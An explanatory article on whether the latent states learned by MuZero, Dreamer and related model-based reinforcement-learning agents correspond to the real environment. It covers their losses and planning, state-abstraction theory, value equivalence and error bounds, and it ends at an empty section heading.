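# Do the latent states of MuZero, Dreamer and similar agents match the real environment?

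## How MuZero and Dreamer learn and plan in latent states

MuZero and Dreamer are two families of reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Both learn a model of their environment, made up of neural networks that predict what will follow from an action, and use its predictions in place of some of the real experience that a simpler agent would need. These predictions are latent states, vectors of numbers internal to the networks, rather than images or board positions. People can't check a latent state by looking at it, as they could check a predicted image for a missing paddle. It therefore takes measurement to find out whether the vectors match real situations, how far a chain of predicted vectors departs from what would really have happened, and how much a plan based on them can be trusted.

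### States, observations and learned models

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process, described in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026). At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives a numerical reward $r_t$. In the Atari game Pong, the state is roughly the positions and velocities of the ball and the two paddles, the actions are joystick movements, and the reward is $+1$ when the agent scores and $-1$ when its opponent does.

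A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A good policy is one with a high expected return, where the return adds up future rewards and discounts the later ones:

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. MuZero on Atari and DreamerV3 both use 0.997, so a reward about 231 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows a given policy.

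Agents often do not see the environment's state directly. They receive an observation $o_t$, such as a screen image, and one frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is travelling, so the agent needs a summary of its past observations and actions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) explains that predicting raw images at every step is impractical, so many methods learn a compact vector as the summary and predict how it changes. This vector is the latent state. An agent with such a model can predict the latent states that would follow a series of actions without taking those actions in the environment. Oh uses "trajectory" for a sequence of real interaction and "rollout" for a sequence that a model generates. The distinction matters here because whether latent states match the real environment depends largely on how well rollouts match trajectories.

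### MuZero's three networks and its loss

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three networks. An encoder $h$ turns past observations into a latent state. A dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. A prediction function $f$ reads a policy and a value off a latent state. In the notation of He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, with the step count in brackets to keep it apart from a power:

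$$z_t^{(0)} = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (\hat r_t^{(k)},\, z_t^{(k+1)}) = g(z_t^{(k)}, a_{t+k}), \qquad (p_t^{(k)}, v_t^{(k)}) = f(z_t^{(k)})$$

The subscript is the real time step of the encoder's latest observation, and the superscript is the number of steps the dynamics function has taken since. So $z_t$ (short for $z_t^{(0)}$) is an encoding, and $z_t^{(3)}$ is an unrolled latent state, a forecast for three actions later made without new observations. The input history for $h$ depends on the game. It is the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them in Atari, the last 8 board positions in Go, and the last 100 in chess, where a shorter history would make some draws unpredictable.

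Training works on stored stretches of real play. The encoder maps the observations up to time $t$ to $z_t$. The dynamics function then runs for $K$ steps on the actions that the agent really took; Schrittwieser and colleagues used $K=5$ throughout. At every step the loss compares three predictions with three targets:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \ell^r\!\left(r_{t+k},\, \hat r_t^{(k)}\right) + \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^v\!\left(y_{t+k},\, v_t^{(k)}\right) + \ell^p\!\left(\pi_{t+k},\, p_t^{(k)}\right)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

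The reward target $r_{t+k}$ is the reward the agent received. The policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ is the distribution over moves that a tree search produced at step $t+k$ of play. The value target $y_{t+k}$ is the final result in board games. On Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next $n$ real rewards plus the search's estimate of value from there on. The last term penalises large network weights $\theta$. The functions $\ell$ are squared errors or cross-entropies, depending on the game. The gradient of the whole sum flows back through all five applications of $g$ and into $h$, so the three networks learn together.

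The replay data contain the real observation $o_{t+5}$ from five actions after time $t$, and the encoder could turn it into a latent state $z_{t+5}$. But this loss doesn't compare $z_{t+5}$ with the predicted state $z_t^{(5)}$, or train either vector to reproduce the screen. The two may be far apart as long as $f$ and $g$ produce the right numbers from both. Schrittwieser and colleagues say this is by design. They write that the internal state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it", and they consider this an advantage because the model need not use capacity on detail that is irrelevant to rewards or moves. Theorists have since formalized the idea as value equivalence, and other researchers have added the missing comparison as an extra loss.

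### Monte Carlo tree search over latent states

MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures and explores the promising ones more. The root of the tree is $z_t$, the encoding of the current situation, and every other node is an unrolled latent state. The search runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, and each simulation has three stages.

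In the selection stage the simulation starts at the root and walks down the existing tree. At each node $z$ it takes the action that maximises

$$Q(z,a) + C(n)\,P(z,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(z,a)}, \qquad C(n) = c_1 + \log\!\left(1 + \frac{n+1}{c_2}\right)$$

Here $Q(z,a)$ is the average return that earlier simulations found after taking action $a$ at $z$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. $N(z,a)$ is the number of times earlier simulations took that action there, and $n$ is the sum of these counts over all actions at the node. $P(z,a)$ is the probability that $f$ assigns to the action. He et al. call it the policy prior to distinguish it from the policy that the search produces. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$. With 800 simulations, the logarithm reaches only about 0.04, so $C(n)$ stays close to 1.25.

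When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, the expansion stage calls $g$ once to produce a new latent state and its reward, and $f$ once to produce a policy and value for that state. The backup stage then goes back along the path. For each node, it sums the discounted predicted rewards from there to the new leaf, adds the leaf's discounted value $v$, and updates the running average $Q$ with the total. When the search ends, MuZero samples its move in proportion to the root's visit counts raised to the power $1/T$, where $T$ controls how greedy the choice is.

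The policy prior can keep MuZero's search from trying an action at all. If 49 simulations have passed through a node without trying an action whose prior is 0.01, that action's $Q$ is still at its initial zero and its bonus is $0.01 \times 7 \times 1.25$, or about 0.09. Any alternative with a rescaled value above 0.09 scores higher even without its own bonus. MuZero uses 50 simulations on Atari, so the search will usually finish without trying the unlikely action, leaving aside the random noise that the algorithm adds for exploration. The prior therefore determines which parts of the learned model the search uses, and errors elsewhere in the model can go unnoticed.

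The search also uses the model in ways that training does not directly cover. Its branches can run past five steps, the length over which the loss unrolled the dynamics function. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, searched with an exact simulator that supplied legal moves and recognised finished games. MuZero can consult the real environment only at the root, where it rules out illegal moves. Deeper in the tree, a simulation may try an illegal move or continue after checkmate. Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on learning to handle both problems. The policy network soon stops predicting actions that never occur in its data, and training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the predicted value should stay constant.

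MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and in 2019 it set a record on the 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times the human reference. These results show that the whole system worked, but they don't separate the model's contribution from that of the policy and value networks.

### Dreamer's prior and posterior latent states

Dreamer's model does have to account for what the agent sees. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third generation of the agent, which the literature usually calls DreamerV3. Its model is a recurrent state-space model, and its latent state has two parts. Write $d_t$ for the deterministic part, a recurrent memory, and $e_t$ for the stochastic part, a set of discrete variables that the model samples, so that $z_t = (d_t, e_t)$. (Hafner and colleagues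 write $h_t$ for the memory, a letter that already names MuZero's encoder.) Three networks produce them:

$$d_t = F(d_{t-1}, e_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat e_t \sim p(\hat e_t \mid d_t), \qquad e_t \sim q(e_t \mid d_t, o_t)$$

The model updates its memory from the previous latent state and action. A dynamics predictor $p$ uses only this memory to give a distribution over the current stochastic part. An encoder $q$ gives another distribution using the new observation. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) uses the Bayesian names for these distributions, calling the first the prior and the second the posterior. In Pong, just after the ball hits a paddle, the prior might spread over several rebound angles, and the posterior, which uses the next frame, would concentrate on one.

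Further networks read the latent state. One predicts the reward, one predicts whether the episode continues (a flag $c_t$), and a decoder reconstructs the observation. The loss has three parts with weights 1, 1 and 0.1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\log p(o_t \mid z_t) - \log p(r_t \mid z_t) - \log p(c_t \mid z_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\!\big(1,\, \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\,]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\!\big(1,\, \mathrm{KL}[\,q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\,]\big)$$

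The prediction loss penalises the model when it cannot reconstruct the image, the reward and the continuation flag from the latent state. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The symbol sg marks a stop-gradient, which means that training treats whatever is inside it as fixed. The dynamics loss therefore moves the prior towards the posterior, which improves the forecasts, while the representation loss moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes the latent states easier to forecast. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists this arrangement, called KL balancing, among the choices that keep Dreamer's training stable.

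The two aims conflict because the easiest latent state to predict is one that carries no information. Hafner and colleagues guard against this with the low weight on the representation loss and with the $\max(1, \cdot)$, which switches both KL losses off once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Training can therefore leave a small mismatch between prior and posterior uncorrected. Hafner and colleagues also note that the right balance used to depend on the scene. Visually complex scenes contain a lot of detail that control does not need. In games with simple graphics, a few pixels can be essential, such as those showing a ball, and the latent state must keep them.

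Dreamer then learns its behaviour inside the model. Starting from the encodings of stored observations, it generates rollouts with a horizon of 16 steps. At each step a policy network, the actor, picks an action, and the dynamics predictor supplies the next prior latent state, with no observation to correct it. A second network, the critic, learns to predict returns from

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma c_t m_t, \qquad m_t = \lambda G_{t+1} + (1-\lambda) v_t$$

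where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are now predictions of the model, $v_t$ is the critic's own estimate, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the later return $G_{t+1}$ gets against that estimate. At the end of the rollout, step $T$, the return $G_T$ is just the critic's estimate $v_T$. The actor learns to make actions more likely when their return beat the critic's estimate, with a small bonus for staying random enough to explore. Hafner and colleagues also train the critic on real replayed rewards, at a weight of 0.3 against 1 for the imagined ones, which helps where rewards are hard to predict. The actor's training uses imagined returns only.

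When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it encodes the latest observation and samples an action from the actor, "without lookahead". An error in its model can still cause the actor to learn, during training, behavior that earns high reward only in imagined trajectories. An error in MuZero's model can distort both the search that selects each action and the training targets that the search produces.

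The two agents' losses also differ in what they compare and over how many steps. Dreamer's KL losses compare latent states directly, but only over a single step. During training, the memory runs on posterior states, so each prior predicts one step ahead from a latent state that an observation has just corrected. In imagination, the model predicts each prior from the previous one. MuZero trains over five chained steps but compares only the outputs, not the latent states. Neither agent's loss requires a latent state several steps into a rollout to match the encoding of what really happened.

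### Related designs and where the agents stand in 2026

*TD-MPC2* (2023) presents an agent without a decoder for continuous control tasks, such as moving robot joints. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) gives the usual reason for omitting the decoder: reconstructing images takes a lot of computation, and much of what they contain is irrelevant to control. TD-MPC2 still trains its dynamics model to predict the next observation's encoding, the reward and the value. It plans at every step by sampling many short action sequences, scoring them in the model and shifting the sampling distribution towards the better ones. *Dream-MPC* (2026) explains that some of the samples come from a learned policy, and that each search starts from the previous step's solution, shifted forward by one step.

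Joint-embedding world models also don't use reward. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeWM, which learns from recorded images and actions with two loss terms. One is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next encodings. The other pushes the encodings as a group towards a Gaussian distribution, to stop them from collapsing onto a single point. To plan, LeWM encodes an image of the goal and searches for actions whose rollout ends near that encoding. Errors accumulate as the rollout gets longer, so the agent carries out only the first few actions before it encodes a new observation and plans again.

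| Agent | What training asks of the latent state | How the agent picks an action |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Correct rewards, values and policies over 5 unrolled steps | Tree search in the model at every move |
| Dreamer (third generation) | Reconstruction of observations; correct rewards; prior close to posterior over one step | Policy network alone, after training on imagined rollouts |
| TD-MPC2 | Correct rewards and values; match with the encoding of the next observation | Search over short action sequences, with help from a policy network |
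| LeWM | Match with the encoding of the next observation; Gaussian spread | Search for actions that lead to the encoding of a goal image |

Researchers still use these designs. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts MuZero among the major families of deep reinforcement learning. *DiffDreamer* (2026), an October paper on flying quadrotors, treats DreamerV3 as the representative framework for learning from a world model and builds on it. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced a newer version, Dreamer 4, and reported that it learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded data alone. They also acknowledge that earlier world models could not accurately predict how objects interact in complex environments.

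### Three senses of correspondence

Whether latent states "match" the environment depends on what a match would be, and researchers have tested at least three different things.

The weakest claim about structure is decodability, which means that some function recovers the true variables of the environment, such as the ball's position, from $z_t$. Researchers test it by training a probe, a small model that predicts a known variable from frozen latent states. Dynamic consistency is a claim about rollouts. It holds when the unrolled state $z_t^{(k)}$ is close to $z_{t+k}$, the state encoded from real observations after the same $k$ actions. In an environment with chance events, it holds when the model's distribution over latent states agrees with the real one. Decision sufficiency is a claim about use. It holds when the latent state contains everything a good choice of action depends on, so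 that no two situations that require different actions share one latent state.

None of these properties guarantees the others. An encoder that maps every observation to the same constant vector is perfectly consistent, since the forecast is always correct, but nothing can be decoded from that vector. LeWM's second loss term is there to prevent this collapse. A latent state for Pong that omits the background colour is sufficient for decisions, although the colour can't be decoded from it. An encoder that copies the true state makes every variable decodable, but if the dynamics function is badly trained, the rollouts will be wrong from the first step. MuZero's loss also allows $f$ to give the right policy and value for an unrolled latent state that is very different from the encoding of the observation at the same step.

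Berger and colleagues ran Dreamer-type models on four simulated control tasks from unfamiliar starting points. They found rollouts that bent back towards regions of latent space well covered by the training data while the real system went elsewhere, though they present their plots of this behaviour as observations, not proof. Each latent state in such a rollout resembles the encoding of a possible situation, but not the one the actions would have produced, so a test that looked at the states one at a time could easily miss the error.

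Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) warn in their paper on *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for testing world models, that success on familiar tasks does not guarantee that a model's latent dynamics will stay stable over time or hold up when someone intervenes on the environment. An agent's high score is good evidence of decision sufficiency in the situations its own policy leads to. It is much weaker evidence for the situations the policy avoids, which a planner must judge correctly to keep avoiding them.

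## What theory says a latent state must preserve

A latent state can be good enough for every decision and still leave out much about the environment. Well before MuZero, researchers studying state abstraction worked out how much it may leave out. A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that gives each environment state $s$ an abstract state $z=\phi(s)$. An agent that sees only $z$ has to treat all states with the same $z$ alike. MuZero's encoder is an abstraction in this sense if its input determines the state.

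A coarse abstraction, which groups many states together, gives the agent a smaller problem to solve. It also discards more information about the environment, and a coarse enough abstraction discards information the agent needs.

### Five ways of grouping states

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe five types of abstraction for Markov decision processes (MDPs), drawing on a unified treatment that the three published in 2006. The finest of the five is bisimulation, also known as model-irrelevance. It lets two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ share a group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $z'$,

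$$r(s_1,a)=r(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s':\,\phi(s')=z'} p(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s':\,\phi(s')=z'} p(s'\mid s_2,a)$$

So both states give the same reward for each action, and each action has the same probability of leading to a given group from either state. The individual next states can differ.

The other four types compare values. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent acts optimally after that action. Walsh and colleagues check two uses of each abstraction. In planning, the agent solves the grouped problem with a standard algorithm such as value iteration and uses the resulting policy in the real environment. In Q-learning, the agent has no model and moves its estimate for $(\phi(s_t),a_t)$ towards $r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\phi(s_{t+1}),a')$ after every step.

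| What grouped states share | Exact condition | Is the best plan for the groups optimal in the environment? | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and next groups (bisimulation) | The two equations above | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Values under every policy | $Q^\pi(s_1,a)=Q^\pi(s_2,a)$ for all $\pi$ and $a$ | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal values | $Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)$ for all $a$ | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
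| A best action and its value | Some $a^*$ is optimal in both, with $Q^*(s_1,a^*)=Q^*(s_2,a^*)$ | Yes | May fail to converge unless the agent keeps its behaviour fixed; the greedy policy is optimal either way |
| A best action | Some $a^*$ is optimal in both | Not always | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

A latent state needs to preserve less to evaluate one given policy than to search for a better one, because values only have to agree under that policy. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) studies abstraction for this narrower purpose, using data from a different policy.

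A small grid world by Walsh and colleagues shows how the state can shrink as an abstraction preserves less. The agent has a position $(X,Y)$, a colour and a counter. The colour and the counter each have $d$ possible values, and a separate action changes each one. Changing the colour carries a larger penalty for some colours than for others, so an abstraction that keeps all optimal values must keep the colour, but it can drop the counter. One that keeps only the best action and its value can also drop the colour, because the best action never changes it. One that keeps only the best action reduces the state to $X$, but standard planning on $X$ alone then gives a suboptimal policy.

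Bisimulation refers only to rewards and transitions, so anyone with a model of the environment can compute it. The coarser groupings depend on optimal values, which one usually knows only after solving the problem. Walsh and colleagues accept this because they want to reuse the grouping on related problems. That reason doesn't apply to a deep agent like MuZero, which learns its values and its grouping together, so errors in each affect how the other is learned.

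### Three states that tell the groupings apart

Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and the discount factor is 0.5. In A, "left" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In B, "left" gives a reward of 0 and leads to C, where every action gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. In both A and B, "right" gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode.

Going left is worth 1 from A and $0+0.5\times 2=1$ from B. Going right is worth 0 from both. Later actions can't change these values, so A and B have equal values under every policy. Bisimulation still separates them because going left gives different immediate rewards and leads to different states.

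If we add a second action to C that gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode, then "left" in B is worth $1-q$ under a policy that takes this action with probability $q$, while "left" in A is still worth 1. A and B no longer have the same values under every policy, but they still have the same optimal values, because an optimal agent in C chooses the action with reward 2.

Two more changes produce the coarsest groupings. If "right" in A gives a reward of 0.5, its optimal value differs between the two states, but "left" is still the best action in both and still worth 1. If "left" in A gives a reward of 3, the states have only their best action in common. Merging them then preserves the correct action in A and B but can cause a mistake in an earlier state. Suppose that an earlier state D offers "left", which gives no reward and leads to A, and "right", which gives a reward of 0.1 and leads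 to B. The true values of these actions are $0.5\times 3=1.5$ and $0.1+0.5\times 1=0.6$. A planner that can't distinguish A from B treats both actions as leading to the same state, so it chooses "right" for the extra 0.1.

MuZero's reward loss would separate A from B even in the original version of the example, where their values agree under every policy. If A and B had the same latent state, the dynamics function would have to output a single reward for "left" where the real rewards are 1 and 0. With equal amounts of data from both and a squared-error loss, the best prediction is 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.25 every time. Training therefore pushes their latent states apart, although a planner with correct values doesn't need the distinction.

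Finally, paint the walls. Suppose that the wall is red or blue, that the colour changes on its own, and that it affects neither rewards nor the agent's movements. All five groupings allow the red-walled A to share a group with the blue-walled A. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, define such irrelevant variables exactly. The full state splits into a relevant part $x$ and a noise part $\xi$ whose transitions factorise as

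$$p(x',\xi'\mid x,\xi,a)=p(x'\mid x,a)\,p(\xi'\mid\xi)$$

and the reward depends on $x$ and $a$ alone.

The claim that bisimilar states have equal values under every policy holds only for policies that ignore the irrelevant variable, which here is the color of the walls. Suppose a policy takes the 2 in C when the wall is red and the 0 when it is blue. "Left" in B is then worth 1 with red walls and 0 with blue ones, because the color affects the policy even though it has no effect on the environment. Luo and colleagues prove that a version of bisimulation that depends on the policy filters out noise under the same condition, that the policy doesn't react to the noise.

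### Value equivalence

State abstraction determines which situations may share a latent state. An agent that plans also needs a model of what happens next. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this model only has to give the right results in the calculations the agent uses it for.

Planning by value consists largely of one calculation, the Bellman update. It takes any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and replaces that number with the expected reward for one step plus the discounted number at the next state:

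$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

Let $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ be the same update with the model's rewards and transitions in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v=\mathcal{T}_\pi v$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$.

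The original three-state example shows how much value equivalence depends on the choice of the two sets. Suppose a model is correct except that "left" in B gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode instead of leading to C. If $v$ is the true value function, with $v(C)=2$, the real update for "left" in B gives $0+0.5\times 2=1$ and the model's update gives $1+0=1$, so the model is value equivalent for this function. If $v$ is 0 everywhere, the real update gives 0 and the model's gives 1, so adding this second function to $\mathcal{V}$ rules the model out.

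Grimm and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the class of acceptable models, and the true model always stays in it. They also bound how fast the class shrinks when the rewards are known. With $m$ policies and $k$ functions, where none in either set is a combination of the others, the transition models that remain form a set of dimension at most

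$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|-mk\big)$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has $9\times 10\times 4=360$ free transition probabilities. Take four policies, each of which always chooses one of the four actions. With five functions, the bound falls to 200, and with ten it falls to 0, so only the true transitions are left. With a single policy, ten functions still leave a bound of 300, because one policy can't reveal what each separate action does. A function that is a weighted sum of functions already in $\mathcal{V}$ changes nothing.

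The practical case for value equivalence is about limited capacity. A network that can't represent the whole environment has to get something wrong, and the usual training method fits the observed transitions as closely as possible without accounting for which errors matter for planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that this method can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one. In 2020 they compared the two approaches on a four-room grid, a game of catch and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Policies from the value-equivalent models did better, most clearly where the models had the least capacity. Because the problems were small and the data came from random play, the results don't show how large the benefit is for an agent like MuZero.

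### Proper value equivalence and optimal plans

Value equivalence for all policies and all functions leaves only the true model, which defeats the purpose. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, found a weaker requirement that still guarantees good plans. They apply the Bellman update $k$ times in a row, compare only the final results, and let $k$ grow without limit. Repeated updates converge to the policy's true value function whatever function one starts from, so the set $\mathcal{V}$ drops out of the definition. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

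$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value function of $\pi$ in the model and $v_\pi$ its value function in the environment. The model with the shortcut from B passes this test in the original example, since it gives every state the right value under every policy. He and colleagues connect the two theories on this point. They note that such models correspond to abstractions that keep the values of the policies in $\Pi$.

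If a model is proper value equivalent for all deterministic policies, which choose a single action in each state, then any policy that is optimal in the model is optimal in the environment. The set of policies needn't include those that randomise. Leaving them out can admit more models, and Grimm and colleagues found that this helped when they restricted a model's capacity. But removing any deterministic policy puts the guarantee at risk, because that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might underestimate its value. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has $4^{10}$ deterministic policies, which is over a million. No agent checks its model against all of them, and whether MuZero's loss comes close to this target is a separate question.

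The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the version where C has an action with a reward of 0, the shortcut model overvalues B for any policy that chooses this action, so it violates the condition. It still gives the optimal plan from every state, which is to go left in A and B and choose the action with a reward of 2 in C.

A proper value-equivalent model can still be unrealistic. In their 2021 experiments, Grimm and colleagues trained models of this kind on a four-room grid, picked one at random, and ran the environment's optimal policy in it. The simulated agent made many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't permit, but the model's errors balanced out so that every policy kept its correct value. A proper value-equivalent model may also give any dynamics to a feature that doesn't affect any policy's value. If wall colour doesn't affect value, for example, an agent could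 plan perfectly with a model in which the walls change colour at every step, even though the real walls are always red.

### Predicting the next latent state

Other researchers require more of a latent state: together with the action, it must predict the next latent state. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, call such an abstraction self-predictive. It satisfies two conditions for some latent reward function $R_z$ and latent transition function $P_z$:

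$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a]=R_z(\phi(s),a),\qquad P(z'\mid s,a)=P_z(z'\mid\phi(s),a)$$

When the agent doesn't observe the full state, $s$ becomes the history of observations and actions. In a Markov decision process, the two prediction tasks express the two requirements of bisimulation.

The second equation is also an exact, one-step form of dynamic consistency. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that model-irrelevance is equivalent to this kind of agreement between model and environment. The proof uses coalgebra, a branch of mathematics that describes systems by how they change from one step to the next. If the agreement is perfect for one step, it is perfect for any number of steps, because each prediction starts from the right distribution, so predictions can drift only if training is imperfect. Value equivalence does not guarantee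 this, as the diagonal moves showed.

Predicting the next latent state isn't enough by itself, since an encoder that outputs a constant does it perfectly. Ni and colleagues prove that it becomes enough in combination with correct optimal values. An agent whose latent states satisfy the transition condition and also yield $Q^*$ can compute the expected reward without having learned it:

$$R_z(z,a)=Q^*(z,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim P_z}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(z',a')\Big]$$

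In the three-state example, this gives $1-0=1$ for "left" in A and $1-0.5\times 2=0$ for "left" in B, which are the real rewards. The formula works only if A and B have separate latent states, and the two conditions ensure that they do. "Left" leads from A to the end of the episode and from B to C, and those two outcomes can't share a latent state because the end is worth 0 and C is worth 2.

Ni and colleagues classify earlier agents by the conditions their encoders would meet if training reached its optimum. DeepMDP, which Gelada and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains for correct values, rewards and next latent states, so its target is self-predictive. The same is true of TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, and of EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero. Subramanian and colleagues' framework of approximate information states extends the idea to partially observed environments and lets the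 designer choose whether to predict the next latent state or the next observation. At that optimum, MuZero's latent states would yield optimal values and rewards, but Ni and colleagues list MuZero's type of abstraction as "unknown".

They also define an abstraction finer than bisimulation, one that predicts the next observation. An encoder of this type has to keep the wall colour, because the wall is in the picture. Every such encoder is self-predictive, and every self-predictive encoder preserves the optimal values, but the reverse doesn't hold in either case. They place a 2019 predecessor of Dreamer in this category, and Dreamer's own loss has the same components. Dreamer's training therefore requires its latent states to preserve more than any of the five groupings does.

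Minimising the usual loss for next-latent prediction may not be enough to meet the definition. Many agents minimise the squared distance between a single predicted vector and the encoding of what came next. If an action leads to the encodings $+1$ and $-1$ with equal probability, the best single prediction is 0, which may not be the encoding of anything. Ni and colleagues treat correct prediction of the average as a separate, weaker condition. The two conditions are equivalent when the environment is deterministic.

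Another line of work turns bisimulation into a distance, since two learned vectors are hardly ever exactly equal. In the form that Luo and colleagues use, the distance between two states adds the difference in their rewards to the distance between their next states:

$$d(s_1,s_2)=c_R\,|r_1-r_2|+c_T\,W_d\big(p(\cdot\mid s_1),\,p(\cdot\mid s_2)\big)$$

Here the rewards and transitions are those under one policy, $c_R$ and $c_T$ are weights, and $W_d$ extends $d$ from single states to distributions. Under the policy that goes left, with $c_R=1$ and $c_T=0.5$, the distance between C and the end of the episode is 2, so the distance between A and B is $1+0.5\times 2=2$, although both have value 1. An encoder trained to reproduce these distances will separate states that have the same value.

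Luo and colleagues tested five methods of this kind in 370 task configurations with distractions such as noise and background videos. DeepMDP, which has no distance loss, was a strong baseline. One distance-based method succeeded on tasks without images largely because of its next-latent prediction loss and feature normalisation. Training the encoder with the distance loss alone helped only marginally to filter out distractions. This is fairly good evidence that, in practice, much of the benefit that the theory of bisimulation distances was supposed to explain comes from next-latent prediction.

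### How small errors in a model affect its plans

Trained networks satisfy none of these conditions exactly. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, studies four families of approximate abstraction. In each family, a policy that is optimal in the abstract problem loses a bounded amount of value in the original problem. The bound for a self-predictive model takes a few lines to derive.

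Let $\hat V$ be the optimal value function of the latent model and $\hat Q$ the corresponding action values. Suppose that the model's reward is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the average of $\hat V$ over the predicted next latent states is within $\delta$ of its average over the encodings of the real next states. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between $Q^*(s,a)$ and $\hat Q(\phi(s),a)$. That difference has three sources: the reward error, the transition error, and the value error at the next state, which is at most $\Delta$ again. So $\Delta\le\varepsilon+\gamma\delta+\gamma\Delta$, and therefore

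$$\Delta\le\frac{\varepsilon+\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The same argument bounds the error in the model's value estimate for the policy that is optimal in the model. Adding the two error bounds shows that this policy falls short of the true optimum by at most $2(\varepsilon+\gamma\delta)/(1-\gamma)$.

With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward error of 0.01 and no transition error, the loss is at most 0.04. With MuZero's Atari discount factor of 0.997, the loss could be as high as 6.7, because the bound allows for errors that add up over hundreds of steps without cancelling.

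Two of the assumptions are hard to meet. First, the errors $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are worst cases over all states and actions, including those the agent has never tried, whereas a training loss is an average over those it has tried. Second, $\delta$ is an error in values rather than a distance between latent states, and two almost identical latent states can have very different values unless there is a limit $L$ on how fast $\hat V$ changes as the latent state moves. With such a limit, $\delta$ is at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. DeepMDP trains on a distance of this type.

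Grimm and colleagues give a different bound in their 2021 paper, for an agent that doesn't yet know the true value function of its policy and has only an estimate $v$:

$$\lVert v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v_\pi\rVert_\infty\le(\gamma^k+\gamma^n)\,\lVert v_\pi-v\rVert_\infty+\lVert\mathcal{T}_\pi^n v-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v\rVert_\infty$$

The left side measures how far the model is from proper value equivalence for the policy $\pi$. The right side contains the error in the value estimate and the mismatch between $n$ real updates and $k$ updates in the model. The double bars with the subscript $\infty$ again mean the largest error over all states. For $k=n=5$ and a discount of 0.997, the bound multiplies the value error by about 1.97. The bound also covers only one policy, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires proper value equivalence for every deterministic policy. Grimm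 and colleagues left performance guarantees for other sets of policies as an open problem.

### Which true variables may be missing

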